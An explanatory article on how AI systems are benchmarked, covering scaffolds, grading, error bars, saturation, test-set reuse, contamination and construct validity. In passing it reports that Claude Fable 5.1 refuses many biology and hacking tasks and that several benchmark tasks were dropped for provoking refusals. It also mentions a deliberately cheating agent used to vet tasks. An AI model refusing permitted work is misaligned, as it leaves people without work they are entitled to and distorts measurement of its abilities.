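# How AI systems are tested, and what a test of general intelligence would require

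## How an AI system is tested

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any procedure that runs the system on chosen tasks to support a claim about it. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new system is better than the last one and safe enough to release. Governments, investors and the public use the published results to judge how fast the technology is improving. Most of those results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, shared so that people can compare systems. Each task in a benchmark is called an item.

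Shared tests have a long history in AI, and they helped to redirect research in 1987 and 2012. For most of that history, a system did one job, such as labelling photographs, and its benchmark was a set of examples of that job. The leading systems of 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and attempt almost anything a person could do at a computer, so people now want tests to show whether such a system has general ability, and how much.

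### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation needs a system, test items, a rule for scoring the answers, something to compare the score with, and a claim based on that comparison.

The system being tested usually includes more than a model. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a scaffold to edit a file or search the web. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and software around the model that let it attempt a task. Even when the scaffold is fixed, it can be unclear what is being tested. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that touch on biology or hacking, so the testing company Vals AI passed the refused tasks to two other Claude models. For the same run of one coding benchmark, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% if the other models' successes count, and 79.0% if the refused tasks count as failures.

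A score also means little until it is compared with another, usually that of a rival system or an earlier version. Sometimes the comparison is with a human baseline, which is the results of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, rescales scores so that the human baseline on each test equals 100%, and 105% then means 5% better than the people. The resulting chart is easy to read, but it doesn't show who the people were, how long they had or what tools they could use, and any of these can change the baseline a lot. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human baselines out of its analysis because many benchmarks have none and the rest measure them inconsistently.

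A claim based on test results can be as narrow as "this system solved more of these items than that one" or as broad as "this is the best system for software engineering". The broader claim depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

### One run, from the items to the published number

Terminal-Bench is easy to follow from start to finish because its maintainers publish most of their decisions. It tests agents (models whose scaffold lets them act over many steps) on work done through a computer's command line, such as configuring a server or training a small model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each item has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer to work in), tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

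Test designers first choose which items to include. For version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, released in July 2026 with 74 tasks, contributors proposed tasks, and human reviewers and AI judges vetted them. The maintainers then ran a strong agent, an "oracle" agent and a deliberately cheating agent on each task to find any that were impossible or too easy to cheat on. A task can also become unreliable later. Merrill and Shaw (2025), who lead the project, recall a task from the first version that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

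For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Of those eight, two had become too easy, two provoked refusals, two had public solutions that models may already have seen, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. On version 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored about the same, at 34.4% and 33.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, lists their version 4.0 scores as 37.3% and 44.5%. Different run settings may explain some of the change. Removing tasks that provoked refusals probably helped Fable 5, whose filters block or reroute many security and biology prompts.

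The tester next chooses the prompt and the scaffold. The version 3.0 leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex and Fable 5 inside Claude Code, each developer's own product. This comes closer to showing each model's best performance, but nobody can tell how much of a gap in scores is due to the model. The alternative is to use the same scaffold for every model, as the Center for AI Safety does for its dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The wording of the prompt mattered less on a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI's averages for one model ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and sampling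 settings, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Testers must also decide how much memory, processing power and time the agent gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times, changing only the limits on memory and processing power. Scores under the tightest and loosest limits differed by 6 points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent succeed by methods that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large software libraries, so the looser test rewarded a somewhat different skill. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task the same eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely reach.

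The number of attempts can affect a score more than any of this. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with four. The four-try score is useful to someone who can easily check the answers; otherwise, the one-try score is more relevant. Developers also choose an "effort" setting, which controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. OpenAI's table gives each model's highest score at any effort setting. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the reported score slightly even when effort makes no real difference.

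The last component is the grader. The simplest kind is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a key. This is inexpensive, but it can give a misleading score when answers are in the wrong format. Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% for one older model on a four-option science test, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because answers in the wrong format scored zero. Code is usually graded with unit tests, small programs that check whether the new code behaves as it should. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in a separate container from the agent's, which prevents many kinds of tampering. But unit tests can fail correct code. In one SWE-bench Verified item, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used any other name failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*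 (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that an earlier model had not solved consistently, in which experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the items.

Proofs and essays need a person or a model to grade them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Human marking is slow and expensive, so testers often use another model instead. For example, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers Anthropic's models gave on a medical benchmark. This followed the benchmark's intended procedure, and nothing suggests foul play, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can shift a score noticeably.

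At the end of all these choices stands one number: 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Sampling error

Whether those two numbers differ in any meaningful sense depends partly on chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the average score over the whole pool. The test only estimates it, and a different draw of items would have given a different estimate. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For items marked right or wrong,

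standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A system that gets 80% of 400 items right has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 76% to 84%.

Suppose a second system scores 83% on the same test, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.8 points. The second system leads by 3 points, but the 95% interval for its true lead runs from −2.4 to +8.4 points, so the first system might well be better.

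However, this calculation ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. Suppose both are right on 312 items and both wrong on 60, while the first alone is right on 8 and the second alone on 20. The totals are still 80% and 83%, but items on which the systems agree don't affect the difference between their scores, so its uncertainty comes only from the 28 disagreements. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. If the systems had instead disagreed on 92 items, with the first alone right on 40 and the second alone on 52, the same 3-point lead would have remained inconclusive. Developers seldom publish more than the totals, so readers usually cannot tell which case applies.

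Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces the error in a score, since a model may answer the same question differently on each try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-item coding test on which a score of 50% has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing two models item by item and averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error of the difference between them to 1 or 2 points. Neither repeating questions nor adding near-duplicates can make up for having too few items, though. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

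Miller also calculates that, with item-by-item comparison and fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 items to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, by the count in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. By the same formula, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is between 11 and 12 points. GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore no evidence that it is the better agent, but its lead of almost 39 points over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly is, at least for tasks like these. Differences in set-up, such as memory limits, add to the sampling error, which is why Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

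According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for reporting uncertainty in scores, the field mostly treats a score as an exact measurement and reports it without an error bar. The error bars that are reported may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluation software to be 40 to 60% too small.

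### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is now saturated. In OpenAI's September table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and the standard error at those scores is about 1.5 points.

Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. To measure saturation across 60 text benchmarks, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero.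 Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more.

The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it sounds, and less reliable than the index's ranking of benchmarks. The formula replaces the number of items with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so it treats a 400-item test as if it had 20 items, which widens the error bars. When the researchers used the true number of items, the ranking barely changed, but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot cleanly separate saturation from stagnation.

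Scores on individual tests show the pace more clearly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to favour human experts, the best models gained 30 points in a year, according to Stanford HAI. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5's successor, Fable 5, scored 88% on the revised version of the tier, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

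If a benchmark's items are sound and cover the task, saturation means that the systems can do the task. SWE-Bench Pro shows why the items need to be checked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of its items are broken, some because the tests reject correct work and others because they accept incomplete work. A model that passes 80% of the items must have passed many of the broken ones. Faulty items can also make models look less capable than they are. Before the audit of SWE-bench Verified, the top score had risen by only 6 points in six months, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a limit of the models.

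Benchmark makers mostly respond by writing harder items. Six models that scored between 74% and 84% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored between 14% and 34% on version 3.0, and the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, a model from the same developer, grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. But harder items are getting difficult to write. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the usual benchmark design obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can do within hours but a machine cannot. The article suggests dropping at least one of these requirements, for example by posing problems that no human has solved.

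### From one task to any task

Harder items restore the ranking, but they don't settle what it measures. OpenAI's announcement calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supports this with about forty test results, ranging from coding benchmarks to the transcription of string quartets. Each of those tests was designed for a particular kind of work. Miller's standard error describes how well a set of items represents the pool it was drawn from. For a system that labels photographs, the pool is fairly clear, since it consists of more photographs of the same sort. It is less clear for Terminal-Bench, whose items are whatever contributors proposed and reviewers accepted. For a system meant to handle any task, nobody has a list of tasks to draw from, and adding more items of the existing kinds shrinks the error bar but leaves the missing kinds untested.

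## Held-out data and why model rankings have held up

Miller's error bars assume that the system has not seen the test items before. A model that has memorised the answer key gets every item right, and the formula then gives it an error bar of zero. The usual safeguard is a held-out test set. Developers can use the training data however they like, but they use the held-out items only to test the model.

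Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, name three conditions under which a held-out score is a good estimate of how a model will do on new examples. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from the same population as the new examples, and there must be enough of them. Collecting enough items mostly takes money, but keeping them independent of the models gets harder every time someone uses the test.

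### The guarantee, and how reuse breaks it

Suppose a researcher picks one model before looking at the test, and then runs it on n items drawn at random. Its measured accuracy is an average of n right-or-wrong results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average can stray: the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

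ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured accuracies are within ε of the true ones. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. Because ε depends on k only through a logarithm, one test set can serve a huge number of models, as long as everyone fixed their models in advance.

Researchers test a model, look at the score, change something and test again, so each new model depends on the test items through the earlier scores. This can inflate scores. In an extreme case, someone submits 1,000 sets of coin-flip answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items. Each set scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The submitter keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% and, for each item, gives the answer that most of them gave. The sets in this group are right about 50.4% of the time on these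 items, and the majority vote combines their small advantages into a score of about 57%. On new items the vote would be right half the time, because it was made from random guesses.

Cleverer strategies cause larger errors, which in the worst case grow roughly as √(k/n) for k models and n test items. With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the worst-case error is about 32 points, which makes the score useless. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient defence can keep its answers even mildly valid for more than about n² queries that depend on earlier answers.

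The computer scientist Moritz Hardt worked on partial defences. *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method he developed with Cynthia Dwork and others for using the same held-out data repeatedly. He and Avrim Blum also devised the Ladder, a leaderboard that gives competitors a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best, so they learn little about the test from each attempt.

### New test sets for old models

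Meanwhile, image researchers had been reusing two public test sets for years without any such defence. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the worst case the theory allows, this reuse could have accounted for much of a decade's apparent progress.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain.

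Accuracy fell either because the models had adapted to the old test images or because the new images were slightly harder. Adaptation should have hurt recent models most, since they followed more rounds of tuning against the same test, but the best recent models lost least. On CIFAR-10 the top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, so a lead of 10 points grew to 18. Across all the models, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet to about 1.1. The rankings barely changed. ImageNet's top model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, but AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, was 64th on both tests.

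Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can shift. They made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many crowd workers had to agree that a picture showed its class. Average accuracy was 12 points below the original on one version and 2 points above it on another, though all the labels were correct. The experiment can't rule out that reuse of the original test set had inflated every model's score on it by the same few points, but that wouldn't change their ranking.

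A different Miller, John Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse. On passages from other kinds of text, models scored much lower but often kept the same ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a competition website. Entrants see a running ranking based on one held-out set, and the organisers pick winners with another, which they use only once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

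All of these studies stayed fairly close to the original tests, apart from Miller's change of text. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible while keeping its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. ImageNet has human-checked labels and 147 categories of dog. For ImageNot, they took pictures from a web crawl, matched them to classes by caption alone, and chose arbitrary classes that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats". They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, against 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had on ImageNet.

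The result is striking, but the researchers picked the nine designs because each represented a notable advance. Successive designs differ by an average of 3.5 points on ImageNet, and designs with closer scores would probably swap places more often. Both datasets also pose the same kind of problem. Salaudeen and Hardt note that earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues found that rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller and older image collections.

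### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from these experiments that scores change whenever the data change, even between similar datasets, while rankings replicate surprisingly well. He therefore calls rankings, not scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". This defence of benchmarks is narrow, because the essay accepts all the standard complaints as true, including that benchmarks invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. Hardt has also called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026).

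Why would the order survive when the scores don't? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as an illustration. Give each system a skill s, and let the difficulty of the items follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of success on an item depends only on skill minus difficulty, through the cumulative normal curve Φ, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Two systems with skills 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86% on items with μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 76%. Any change in μ or σ moves both scores, but the more skilled system always stays ahead. Label errors that affect all systems equally also preserve the order, though they compress the scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, it is best for ranking purposes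 to collect just one label per item and use the remaining effort to label more items.

Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Researchers may have behaved like the Ladder without meaning to, by paying attention only to clear improvements on the best result. They also tried only a small part of the range of possible models, since they trained most models by similar methods on the same data. Miller found that these models made very similar predictions, and proved that such similarity protects against overfitting. The evidence doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed. Hardt concludes that the field avoided serious harm "mostly by sheer luck".

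Many users need to know whether the best model is good enough to use, but even a perfectly stable ranking shows only which models are better than others. A claim that a system can handle a wide range of tasks at a stated level depends on scores, which, unlike rankings, failed to replicate.

The skill model also gives each system a single s for the whole test. That was reasonable for ImageNet, where the contestants had the same training images. But developers of language models choose their own training data, usually keep it secret, and collect much of it from the internet, where benchmark items also circulate.

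### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers who have the data can search for it. The simplest method looks for long identical strings, such as 13 words in a row, and newer checks also look for passages with similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of similarity in meaning. Developers can also remove the suspect items and score the model again, though any overlaps the search missed will remain. *IronLLM* (2026) did this for a small model, and most benchmark scores changed by no more than 2.5 points. A change of that size makes little difference to the model's general level, but it could change its rank, because leading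 models are often closer together than that.

Standard filters may miss a lot of test material in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings. They also found verbatim copies of about half of a logic-puzzle test that Olmo's developers had used to report results. The developers have since fixed this.

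The same researchers then measured how training on rewordings affects a score. They split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, into halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewordings of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one whose items the model had never seen in any form. A related test of detective stories showed no gain, but it was a weak check because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. When rewordings made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate that the team estimated for real training data, the unseen half still gained 10 to 11 points. This shows how much such a rate can raise a score, but it doesn't show how much any published MuSR score is inflated, because the search of Olmo's data had found no MuSR rewordings.

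Outsiders without access to the training data have to question the model instead. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies over 15 turns per item, varying its prompts to elicit details of the task and its solution. Each model reproduced the original bug fix or exact wording from the task description for some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when prompted with only an item's identification code. This method can prove exposure, but a model that fails to reproduce an item may still have learned from it.

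*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models on questions about events, some of which happened before a model's training data ended. Accuracy on those questions was between 5 and 26 points higher than on later ones. This advantage varied by model, so it also changed their ranking. The ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on 94 clean ones, where 1 would mean identical orders. Some of the difference must be chance, since accuracy measured on 94 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. Still, ImageNet's rankings held up under much larger changes to the test.

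### Training on the test task

A model can have an advantage without having seen any test items if its developers gave it practice at the same kind of task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't regard this as cheating. Developers have good reasons to train a model on questions and answers if people will use it to answer questions. But they do so to different degrees, which confounds comparisons between models.

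The researchers compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

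A further experiment showed that memorised items could not easily explain this. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally the completion it rates most likely, and newer models had no lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models had a large lead because they were better at that format. After equal training, they did only modestly better than older models for the same amount of computation.

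Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to rankings. They ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on that benchmark's practice data. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings from each pair of benchmarks agreed. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before the extra training and 88% afterwards.

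So Hardt's thesis holds for language models if they all get the same preparation, but is much weaker for models as their developers release them. Even the 0.76 is probably too high for closely matched models, because the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test can separate the smallest from the largest. The leading systems of 2026 are far bigger, and outsiders often can't retrain them. A ranking after equal preparation shows which model would be best after more training. That helps a company planning to adapt a model, but the unadjusted ranking is more useful to someone who wants to use one today. Neither ranking directly shows how a model handles tasks for which nobody prepared it, which is what claims of general ability are about.

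### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a benchmark score is a target for nearly everyone who builds models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on the test can raise a score. Researchers trained one model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of six whole benchmarks. The first model's average score was 42.5%, and the second's was 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave 61.2%, so including the benchmarks achieved more than half the gain of the larger clean set with about 1% of the data.

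This pressure was present in the ImageNet years too, but the ranking of models held up. A ranking is still informative if all the competitors inflate their scores by similar amounts, and the shared training set left them few ways to inflate by different amounts. Language-model developers don't share a training set, so their scores can be inflated by different amounts. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because gains on it increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It now favours tests whose items experts write in private. Private items are harder to leak, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults. Another proposal is to keep adding items that the current best models get wrong. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt's group has proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

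### Merging many tasks into one ranking

People evaluate general-purpose models on dozens of tests and want one overall ranking. Combining the rankings from many tests is the same problem as combining the ballots of many voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method for three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on who else is running.

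A small made-up example shows how a leaderboard can violate it. Model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weaker models, C and D, join the leaderboard:

| Model | Rank on task 1 | Rank on task 2 | Rank on task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

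B now leads because C and D do better than A on task 3, which pushes A down to fourth there. Neither A's nor B's answers have changed. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular multi-task benchmarks this way. It also reports that the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes, and that no formula removes this trade-off. A test of general ability needs diverse tasks, so its overall ranking is especially sensitive to such changes.

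Averaging the raw scores would stop C and D from affecting the order of A and B, but the tests with the widest spread of scores would then have the most influence on the ranking. A 20-point gap on Terminal-Bench would count ten times as much as a 2-point gap on GPQA Diamond, whether or not command-line work matters ten times as much as science.

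## Whether a test measures the ability it names

Most people who compare AI systems want to know which is the better programmer or reasoner, rather than which does best on the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Researchers can't observe these abilities directly, so they infer them from test results and call them constructs. A leaderboard can have accurate scores, unseen items and a stable ranking, and still rank systems on something other than the construct in its title.

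### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They had no standard measure of anxiety, for example, against which to check a questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that testers assume affects test performance. According to Cronbach and Meehl, construct validity becomes an issue whenever no external criterion or fixed list of contents fully defines what a test should measure.

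Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, so the claim needs more evidence. X also correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case that X measures proneness to anxiety rests on all these results together and on a theory of anxiety that predicts which correlations should appear and which shouldn't. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of predicted relations a nomological network.

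The evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds. Here is what each would look like if someone wanted to use scores at a mathematics olympiad as a measure of reasoning:

| Kind of evidence | Usual name | Example for an olympiad score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ability | Content validity | The problems include all the main kinds of reasoning |
| Agreement with other measures of it | Convergent validity | Systems with high scores also do well on logic puzzles and legal arguments |
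| Disagreement with measures of other things | Discriminant validity | The scores track tests of factual recall less closely than other tests of reasoning |
| Prediction of an outside criterion | Criterion validity | Systems with high scores find more of the real flaws in engineering plans |

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share a format, even if they measure different abilities. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows this with a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three parts of the test, on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental-ability test that used a similar kind of exercise. The results gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate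 ability. Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test combines a trait with a method, such as multiple choice, and that scores reflect both.

### From an olympiad score to "the system can reason"

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Suppose an AI system scores 38 of the 42 points, or about 90%. To conclude from that score that the system can reason, we need at least six premises, each supported by its own evidence.

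1. The system earned its score. Testers need a record of the tools, attempts and human help it had, and markers who applied the usual standard.
2. The problems were new to it. The organisers set new problems every year, so a system whose training ended before the contest can't have memorised the answers, though it may have practised on very similar problems.
3. It would do about as well on other olympiad problems. Six problems are a tiny sample, so this takes results from many more, such as several years' contests.
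4. It solved the problems by reasoning. Testers have to rule out other explanations, such as matching each problem to a solution pattern from the training data. They do this mainly with experiments that change the problems in controlled ways.
5. Olympiad problems are a fair test of reasoning as a whole. This takes a definition of reasoning, a check of how much of it the problems cover, and comparisons with other tests, both of reasoning and of other abilities.
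6. The ability carries over to work outside tests. This takes an outside criterion, such as the flaws in engineering plans.

Even if each premise were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only 53%. If any premise is false, this score is poor evidence that the system can reason, though the system may still be able to.

How much evidence the argument needs depends on what "reason" means. If it means solving hard, unfamiliar mathematics problems, the olympiad tests most of that ability, and the score needs little further support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. An olympiad leaves out much of this, because each problem contains all the information needed to solve it, is certain to have a solution, and doesn't change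 partway through.

### Benchmarks that share a label

If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings of models should agree more with each other than with rankings from benchmarks of other concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems.

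The reasoning benchmarks ranked the AI systems similarly, and the knowledge benchmarks produced much the same ranking. The researchers found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave every system one ability with another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Allowing separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011 when one benchmark was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge. The gain was 0.016 when both were labelled reasoning, so the labels did not correspond to a real division between abilities.

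Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

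The finding about reasoning and knowledge needs some care because the models with published sizes range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger and better-trained models may be better at both reasoning and recall, even if the two are distinct. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring height doesn't test vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this kind of shared influence. Their results still imply that a high score on a typical reasoning benchmark is evidence that a model is capable, but weak evidence that reasoning in particular is its strength.

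### What 445 benchmark papers report

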